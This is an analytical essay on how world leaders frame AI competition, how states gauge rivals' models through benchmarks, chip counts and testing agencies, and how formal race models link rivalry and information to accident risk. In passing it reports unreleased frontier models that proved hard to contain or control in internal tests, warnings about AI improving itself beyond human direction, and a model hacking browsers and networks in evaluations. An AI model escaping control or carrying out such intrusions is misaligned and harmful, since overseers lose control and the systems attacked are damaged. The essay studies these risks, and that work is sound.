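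The Council links the suspension to America's race against China, because it also stopped Chinese developers from distilling the new models. On that reading, France was not the target. Its dependence is hardly less worrying, though, because a country can lose its best cybersecurity tools over a dispute it has no part in.

Sébastien Lecornu, speaking for the French government, said France should not depend on partners who could turn off "the access tap", according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. He was talking about a country bound by treaty to defend France. Putin used a very similar image in November, when he warned of someone pressing a button.

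Emmanuel Macron, France's president, had held this view well before the suspension. In February 2025 he feared that Europe would become merely a consumer of AI and lose control over the technology's direction (Ataman and Quest, *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says*, 2025). That November he told a summit in Berlin that Europe refused to be a "vassal". He used this word for political submission in a commercial sense, saying that Europe did not want to be the client of big American or Chinese suppliers (South China Morning Post, *Europe refuses to be tech 'vassal' of China and US*, 2025). In an interview broadcast in December 2026 he called Europe's dependence on Nvidia's chips "very, very high" and said he wanted to live in a world where he did not depend on anybody (Hindustan Times, *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*).

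European leaders talk about many imports in this way. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), spoke of a "toxic dependency" on Russian fossil fuels and of dangerous dependencies on China for raw materials. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she said that Europe's fate must remain in the hands of Europeans (von der Leyen, 2026). People who have just lived through a gas crisis may see American AI as another dangerous dependency, which is a serious but fairly ordinary worry.

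### Who might monopolise AI

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, came close to rejecting Putin's view outright. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that some countries and companies thought AI was a "strategic asset" that should be developed confidentially, but that India thought differently. He wanted developers to share their code and said that AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier". He also said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India sees fortune. The full speech is on the prime minister's website (PMINDIA, 2026).

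Openness suits India, which has many programmers but no model as good as the best American ones. Modi was also the host, and he used the speech to invite companies to design and develop their products in India. He was unlikely to tell that audience about any fear of Chinese AI. India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan, and its generals may see AI differently.

Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, spoke at the same Moscow conference as Putin in November 2026. He said that access to advanced technology, computing power and skilled people was becoming decisive for states' competitiveness and security, and objected to concentrating critical technologies "in the hands of a narrow circle of players", whom he did not name (Qazinform's *Tokayev calls for global efforts to prevent technological inequality* (2026)). He also spoke of a new stage of competition, but among "countries, companies,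 and individuals" (TASS's *Digital technologies to become key area of Kazakhstan-Russia partnership* (2026)), and a contest that includes individuals is not much like an arms race. Like Putin, he stressed the use of technology, saying that Kazakhstan needs its own technologies and, above all, the ability to apply them in the real economy (the Turkish report *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026)).

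Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made a similar complaint in July 2025 at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. He said AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires.

These leaders all object to a monopoly on AI, but they often fear that a handful of companies will hold it. In 2017 Putin worried that one party would rule the others. Lula and Tokayev seem more worried that their countries will be shut out or overcharged, and having a second and third supplier would ease much of that worry.

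### The nearest thing to Putin's sentence

The British technology secretary Liz Kendall came closer than any of them to the belief in dominance. In April 2026 she told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, that every age has a "defining currency", once the size of a country's navy or the spread of its railways and now AI, and that history favours the countries that master it. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and predicted that countries that harnessed it would build far more powerful armed forces.

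This is still well short of a decisive advantage. Kendall spoke of "countries" that harness AI, and several countries can have strong armies at once. She wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner" that others could not easily do without, which would give it leverage. She did not ask for it to lead the world in AI or to be self-sufficient. Her aim is sensible for a middling power that expects several strong powers to go on existing, but it would make little sense if Britain expected one country to rule the rest, since that country could take what it needed.

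About six weeks after Kendall spoke to people who think about war, her prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave a very different speech about AI to people who invest in companies. *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) began with a soap factory in Warrington that was becoming a data centre, and was mostly about jobs, start-ups and children's safety. It did not mention China or armed forces.

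Economic growth is the main theme elsewhere too. In August 2026 von der Leyen used martial language when she called AI "an economic and technological battle", but she also called it one of the most powerful ways to raise productivity. The National (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, feared that Europe would look like a spectator, sending its skilled workers abroad and paying high prices for American or Chinese AI.

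Andy Burnham, who followed Starmer as prime minister, fears that people could lose control of AI, a fear that none of the three beliefs covers. On 30 November 2026 he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. An AI that nobody controls would threaten Britain whichever country had built it, so this fear gives Burnham a reason to share expertise that he might withhold if he feared a rival.

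### First, second or somewhere in the race

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has promised to make his country one of the top three AI powers, which is about as close to Singer's "rapidly there second" as a country of its size can get. Macron wants Europe to be in the race, and on 3 December 2026 he said it had no other choice if it did not want to consume American or Chinese products (Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026)). He also asked for enough European money to match American and Chinese investment. But Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté* reports him saying the same day that those who adopt AI very quickly will succeed in tomorrow's economy, and a country can do well in a race to adopt AI without having the best model.

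Von der Leyen has gone furthest in denying that rank matters. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europeans did not need to develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, describe this as a major shift from 2025, when she called a European AI "essential for our future independence" (*Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*).

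The shift may be smaller than it looks. A European model could be good enough to keep hospitals running in an emergency without being anywhere near the best. Her argument works only if foreigners keep selling their AI to the countries that use it, and she was speaking three months after the American suspension. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the European think tank interface, made a subtler objection to Soares and Jahangir. She thought that skill at the most advanced level builds on itself, so Europe doesn't need to win but must know enough about models and hardware to keep any lead it has in using them.

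Poorer countries worry about whether they will take part in AI at all. Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, told a summit on AI in Kigali in April 2025 that Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up once again. That fear is unlikely to make a government attack another country. Some Gulf states have few engineers but plenty of money, so they pay for access to AI. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. A government terrified that the United States might cut off its access would not have made so much of its future depend on those chips.

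### What a proper count would need

A dozen or so quotations are too few to show what most leaders think, and these come mainly from politicians who like speaking at AI conferences. Leaders who say nothing about AI probably care less about it, so the quotations are likely to make strong beliefs seem more common than they are.

*AI: Europe Doomed to Manage Its Dependence* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports on an analysis of 25 national AI strategies by the French think tank Digital New Deal. The think tank concluded that most countries remain "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models, despite massive investments, and that they should learn to manage this. The finding suggests that the common fear of dependence is well founded, but it doesn't show which governments have that fear. The Emirates, for example, seem to be dependent without being afraid.

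To test the claim about "most leaders", researchers would have to code each strategy or speech separately for the three beliefs. A single code for "treats AI as strategic" would put Modi's complaint about secrecy in the same category as Bessent's fear that nothing would matter after a Chinese win. Researchers would also need to distinguish "a leader" from "the leader", because many strategies, including Russia's in 2019, promise only to make the country a leader in AI, which dozens of countries can be at once. Confidential surveys of officials would be better still, because officials who answer anonymously have no reason to try to impress anyone, but they would still miss the few people who could order an attack.

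### Words and deeds

A statement is good evidence of a belief only if someone without the belief would be unlikely to make it. Suppose that 20% of leaders really think whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. Suppose also that 90% of them call AI decisive in their speeches, and so do 60% of the others, because they want investment or votes. Out of 100 leaders, 18 believers and 48 non-believers will then call AI decisive. Hearing a leader say this should raise the estimated chance that he is a believer from 20% to only about 27% (18 out of 66).

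Now suppose that 30% of believers, but only 2% of the others, would divert a tenth of the army's budget to a secret AI project. Of the 100 leaders, 6 of the 20 believers and an average of 1.6 of the 80 non-believers would do it, so a leader who did would be about 79% likely to be a believer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to look at what governments do, since an action is strong evidence of belief if believers are much more likely than others to take it.

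Budgets are the most obvious place to look, but announcements make them hard to interpret. In November 2026 Macron proposed mobilising about €50 billion over five years to help the French company Mistral keep developing advanced models (ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026)). When politicians speak of "mobilising" money, they often include money they hope others will spend. Macron leaves office in May 2027, so someone else would have to find most of it. Even a large budget need not reflect an ambition to dominate other countries. Boursorama's *EPR : Macron va annoncer "dans quelques jours" huit nouveaux réacteurs* (2026) puts the estimated cost of France's six planned nuclear reactors at more than €70 billion, and nobody takes them as a sign that France seeks world domination.

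The EU's figures are also inconsistent. Fakti.bg's *Macron* gives two totals for the same plan to build up to seven very large AI computing centres, citing the Commission for more than €30 billion and the Associated Press for about $11.4 billion.

Britain has put £500 million into Sovereign AI, a fund Kendall launched for British AI companies. That is well under a thousandth of the British government's yearly spending, which is oddly little for a government that believes AI is the engine of hard power. A later Budget added another £500 million for what the Prime Minister's Office lists as testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and local councils. UK Sovereign AI's essay *24 months* compares access to advanced AI with access to energy or ammunition, but countries that truly fear running out of ammunition spend much more than this. Still, small budgets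 do not prove that ministers are insincere, since a poor country might fully believe Putin's sentence and spend nothing because it had no chance of winning.

Official advisers in Britain want a plan for AI sovereignty. They warn that without urgent action the country risks becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). This fear seems very unlikely to lead to war.

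Secrecy and export controls would be stronger signs of a belief in dominance. A government that expected AI to decide which countries dominate would guard its best models and refuse to sell what went into them. Little of this is visible outside the three largest AI powers. The Netherlands restricts sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, but it did so under American pressure, so the restrictions are better evidence of the alliance than of what Dutch ministers believe. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) finds that sovereignty is becoming central to French military thinking on AI, and that France also hopes to supply countries that do not want to choose between American and Chinese technology.

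What governments give up to reduce their dependence is the best evidence that they fear it. In June 2026 Lecornu announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would stop using software from Palantir, an American data company. Giving up a tool that an intelligence service relies on is risky, though how risky depends on the replacement. The announcement also came less than a year before a presidential election, when candidates across the political spectrum were calling for independence from America.

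Despite his fears, Macron admits that it is very difficult to get anywhere without Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He wants long-term contracts with such companies and wants them to open factories in France. The Paris AI fair where he demanded European money had opened that morning with speakers from the Saudi oil company Aramco, Microsoft and Dell. The fair gave one of its sessions on sovereignty to the finance chief of an American computer company.

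### How much of "most leaders" survives

Very little of what leaders elsewhere say is a claim about dominance in Putin's sense. Kendall and Tokayev think that AI will add a great deal to a country's power, and many others would surely agree, but this is the milder belief Singer described, that whoever gets AI "will have an advantage". Leaders' private views could be stronger, but if so, their governments' budgets don't reflect them.

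The objection to monopoly describes leaders elsewhere much better, and most of them may well share it. Their objection takes a different form, though. They find it hard to tolerate a supplier who can cut them off, and they respond with subsidies and new contracts. The belief about rank fits France and South Korea, which want to stay close to the front, but it fits Kazakhstan badly, and von der Leyen has publicly rejected it.

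France, Britain and India matter more than the rest for the risk of war because they have nuclear weapons. The French and British governments worry that the United States could switch off their access to AI, and the obvious remedy is to find another supplier. India is harder to judge because it has fought two nuclear-armed neighbours, and its prime minister would be very unlikely to admit fearing those neighbours in a speech welcoming foreign investors.

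## How accurately can states judge each other's AI?

A leader who wants their country to be first in AI, or close behind, needs to know where it stands compared with its rivals. Governments can estimate how advanced a rival's released AI models are to within a few months of progress. They know much less about the models that the rival's companies have not released, and even less about what its armed forces could do with either kind.

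### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

American analysts disproved the missile gap by photographing launch sites. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, while a country must build each missile separately. In *The Epoch Brief*, the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, Stewart (2026) reports an estimate that there could soon be up to nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) if they ran on cheap models.

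What an AI model can do depends on how people use it, whereas a missile's range is roughly fixed. Since late 2024, models have been able to reason for longer before they answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that this makes a model's capabilities harder to judge, because many tasks it fails at low effort become possible with enough computing power. Results also depend on how the instructions are worded. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Chinese model on mathematics using instructions written by its developer, Z.ai. Without those instructions, the scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A government that tests a rival's model can therefore establish a minimum for what it can do, but may still underestimate it.

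The same chips can be used for civilian and military purposes. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or helping to design weapons, and the owner could switch between the two within hours.

### Chips, money, people and spies

Chips are still the best thing to count, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A country's computing power roughly limits how many copies of a model it can run and how large a model it can train.

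The count misses smuggled chips, and Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. It also assigns chips to the country where they are located, although Chinese companies have rented many in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Chips also differ enormously in speed. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips can do up to 25 times as many simple calculations per second as the chip that the Chinese company Huawei is about to launch, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

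Figures for AI spending are easy to find but hard to interpret. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state pays for. The same sum also pays for more of researchers' time in China, where laboratory salaries are roughly an eighth of American ones, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

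Anyone who judged AI developers by staff numbers would have underestimated DeepSeek. At the end of 2025 the Chinese company had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, yet it was one of the Chinese developers that worried Washington most. Stories about star researchers who return to China can lead to the opposite mistake of overestimating Chinese AI. Qian cites a study which found that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Qian is equally doubtful about electricity as a measure of China's strength in AI. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips.

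Espionage could fill some of these gaps. A spy inside a company could report how its unreleased models perform, although the report would be out of date within months and the spy might exaggerate to seem useful. A spy could also steal a model. The government that received it could test it as much as it liked and would also have temporarily caught up, whereas a photograph of a missile does not give a government the missile. If the victims did not notice the theft, they would still believe they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

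### How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (Caixin Global, 2026). Less than three weeks later, CAISI announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models.

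Both findings can be right, because the percentage gap between two models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on problems from one mathematics competition. When good models get nearly everything right, a test can't show how much better one of them is. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

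CAISI tries to get around this by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, which is a much bigger difference than you would expect from the 2.7% figure.

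CAISI based its eight-month estimate on the finding that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, because CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the questions private. Companies can prepare for public tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories buy training data for whichever ones they are behind on. The tests themselves are often poor. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI recently reviewed eight tests and could verify only one, while it judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to grade the other four.

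CAISI is not neutral, however. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the US commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The administration also pushed out one of CAISI's directors after four days because of his ties to Anthropic (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's measurements show the gap between American and Chinese AI widening, while an index by the private company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

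Later estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones mostly fall between four and eight. In July 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as one from February. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government estimate that the leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a finding about AI in general, but UK AISI, which made the estimate, describes tests of hacking. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In October Epoch put the best freely downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

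Measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI have continued to vary. In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of just 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called this the smallest gap on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Later that month the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Within weeks Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi had 47 points on that index and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so it is hard to know how much of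 the reversal was real.

According to Mint, some Chinese engineers think they trail by months or more. Their view is among the better evidence because they know their own models well and their employers gain nothing from the admission.

The gap in capability that a month's lag represents also changes with the pace of progress. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have lagged by four months on average. The gap in capability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. When progress speeds up, a country's lag in months can halve while its gap in capability stays the same. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, describes the months as "denser now".

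### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons before it answers and anyone could download. It seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Investors sold shares in American technology companies, which briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value, and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (136.6) and its o1 from December (142.7), though the scores may come from slightly different versions of the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains three ways to convert these scores into months. R1 was four months behind when measured from o1-mini, the best American model it had overtaken, and one month behind when measured from o1, the next one up. A straight line between the two American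 models gives a gap of almost three months. All three gaps were small by the standards of the time, so there was reason to be surprised at how close R1 was.

Analysts who judged DeepSeek's AI by counting its chips would have been even more surprised by R1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet R1 scored well above GPT-4. An analyst who assumed that capability followed computing power would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. But DeepSeek had hidden very little, since it had published V3, the model from which it made R1, in late December 2024, about a month before the panic over R1.

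Opinion then swung too far the other way. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 similarly shocked Silicon Valley, but thezvi noted that the model's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models. A week later, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict "meh".

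Qian thinks many Americans still feel the DeepSeek shock. They see that China is behind on the benchmarks but wonder what the benchmarks are missing. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, so better measurement of the lead won't reassure them.

Even well-informed people change their estimates quickly. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the United States led China by six to nine months (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Within weeks he was calling GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" (The Next Web, 2026). He may simply have been impressed, but his comparison covered only "currently available" models. The administration was then restricting Anthropic's two best models,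 so a Chinese company could match everything on sale while remaining months behind the best American models.

### The hidden frontier

The comparisons so far are mostly between released models, and leaving out unreleased ones can change the result considerably. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger model than R1, a month before R1 appeared, but did not release it until April 2025. R1 was 3.3 points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index and 7.4 points behind o3. The best models were then improving by about 14 points a year, so those gaps correspond to roughly three months and six months. Including o3 therefore doubles the American lead, although Epoch AI tested the April version, which may have been better than the one OpenAI had in January.

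More of a state's AI capability may now be hidden from other states. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Suppose Chinese officials see that America's released models are seven months ahead of China's, but American companies also have unreleased models that are another five months ahead. The real gap is then twelve months, and Beijing has underestimated the United States. If Chinese companies are also holding back five months of progress, the gap is seven months again, and Washington may underestimate China.

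Learning that a rival has hidden models can lead a state to overestimate AI it had previously underestimated. The phrase "far more powerful" is vague, so a Chinese planner who reasons from the worst case, as American planners did in the Cold War, could take it to mean a two-year lead or something close to superintelligence. The planner would also be inclined to count every hidden model as American power, even though a model that its developers struggle to control may not be much use to the American armed forces, at least for now.

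American officials can also misjudge America's lead over China. They can ask American companies about their unreleased models, but mostly see only what Chinese companies publish. If they compare America's unreleased models with China's public ones, they will overestimate the lead. If they instead assume China has an equally advanced secret project, they may think the race is close when it isn't.

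The Americans probably have the better view, however. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Chinese testers have to use American models as customers do, with the safeguards on, when they can get access at all. The government with more to fear from being behind is therefore likely to have the poorer information. (Whether it would be calmer if it knew more is a separate matter.)

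Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments with such different information will reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and could go to war, each expecting to win.

### Are Chinese companies copying?

American officials think that distillation, or training on the answers of American models, explains how Chinese companies stay so close to American ones with so few chips. The three agencies that accused the companies in September called their efforts "aggressive, malicious", WYSO reported, while China's commerce ministry denied the charge. The White House also claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, but some experts are sceptical, according to Semafor. The blogger thezvi thinks distillation clearly helped but was nowhere near the whole explanation. This seems the most likely answer, since a company would probably use a cheap method that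 helps, but that method alone would be unlikely to produce the largest downloadable model of its time.

How much Chinese companies copy from American models affects what their test scores mean. If they depend on those models' answers, they can follow closely but should slow down when they lose access. Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying in October, and Tom's Hardware expects the gap between American and Chinese models to grow to as much as nine months. But the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips at about the same time, so a wider gap would not prove that copying had kept them close.

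A model trained on another's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on long, unfamiliar tasks. Kimi K3 fits that pattern. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5, according to The Decoder. The American models took complete control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, while Kimi K3 did so in none. CAISI cautions that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on those 41 tasks and is less certain than its estimates for other models.

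Keeping the best American models secret lengthens the American lead, because Chinese developers cannot distil unreleased models. It also makes it harder for China to judge how long that lead is.

### What intelligence agencies have said in public

American intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement describes China's goal but not how close China is to achieving it. A country could also become the most influential by selling cheap, adequate models everywhere, without having the most advanced ones.

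In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would soon be able to cripple governments and businesses. The warning was not specifically about China's AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Seven months later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had broken into six recent versions of the Firefox web browser in an offline experiment, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It failed against Chrome. The Firefox result is alarming, but breaking into a browser is far from crippling a government.

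Public warnings are also written to influence their audience. The Five Eyes agencies wanted companies to repair their software, so they had little reason to emphasize that the danger might be years away. Their private briefings to leaders may be more precise, or they may include more numbers but be just as uncertain.

### A better model is not yet military power

Even if a state could measure a rival's models perfectly, it would still be unsure of the rival's military strength. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often said that adoption of AI was the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". The United States already has more than five million chips devoted to AI, by the paper's rough estimate, but their output has not yet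 changed the foundations of national power.

An army that wants to use a new model has to find a task for it, connect it to secret data and old equipment, test it, buy any hardware it needs and retrain people. This can take far longer than one country's lead over another in getting the model. Suppose country A gets a model eight months before country B, but A's army needs three years to put it to use and B's needs two. B has a working weapon 32 months after A first got the model, and A has one after 36. An analyst who looked only at benchmarks would have expected A to have the weapon first. Russia's self-steering drones are a real example of a country doing better with weapons than you would expect from its models.

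An AI model's abilities carry over to hacking more directly than to other uses, because the model and the target are both software. That makes Beijing's alarm at Mythos easier to understand, but a good test score can still mislead. UK AISI found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but the model had been given access to the network and nobody was defending it during the test. The result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could successfully attack a power grid with a competent security team.

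AI might also increase military power indirectly, by speeding up research. Pruet and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in submarine detection ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have technology they had not expected until the next century, and the last of the United States' twelve new missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. A government worried about that possibility would have to find out what a rival's naval laboratories were doing with their AI, because it would learn little from the AI's benchmark scores.

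## What does fear of falling behind do to a race?

Knowing exactly how good a rival's AI is would not necessarily make a government more careful with its own. In some mathematical models of technology races where competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions, accurate information makes a disaster more likely. The disaster is an accident, such as losing control of an AI. The players can race or hold back, but they cannot attack each other.

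### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

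A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that believes a rival's monopoly on AI is intolerable has an enmity close to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They compare teams that know no team's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% when the teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

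Ignorant teams are careful because each has an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added a point of risk to a victory that would have been safe. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

In this example, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. A strong team can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning. A weak team will probably lose, and the extra risk from cutting corners matters only if it wins, so it has little reason to be careful. The worst risks arise when both teams are weak, because one of them has to win.

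If the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the lead. Suppose their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would drop every precaution if that let it win, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75, for a risk of 25%. Knowing the other team's capability can also lower the risk. If the weaker team had only 0.4, the stronger one would know that it could be completely safe and still win. But close races are common enough in this example that the information raises the risk on average.

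The balance changes with the numbers. The formulas give these chances of disaster, with µ at 2 except in the last row:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

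Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, and governments can do more about enmity than about the other factors. Ignorance is much less safe when there are more competitors. In the last row, where skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, knowing a rival's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was realistic to assume teams racing to build AI wouldn't know how capable they or their rivals were, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is much less true now. Companies know roughly how good their models are, and government testers publish estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind. If the 2013 model of the race is right, the safest case was the one where teams lacked this information, and it no longer applies.

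The model leaves out mistaken beliefs, however, since its teams either know the truth or know that they don't. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, and that a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

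p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

where the e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If d is 0.1, the state wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. A low m means that luck matters a great deal, as it does when nobody is sure how to build the technology.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when it is below. Public knowledge lets states relax if they are far apart but leads them to cut corners if they are close. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by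 cutting corners, so the calming effect outweighs the danger.

This limits the earlier result considerably. Openness between rivals is dangerous when a slight lead would decide the race, but helps in other races. A political leader who believes that a slight lead in AI will be decisive assumes a very high m, and in this model would behave more recklessly than one who expects setbacks and surprises.

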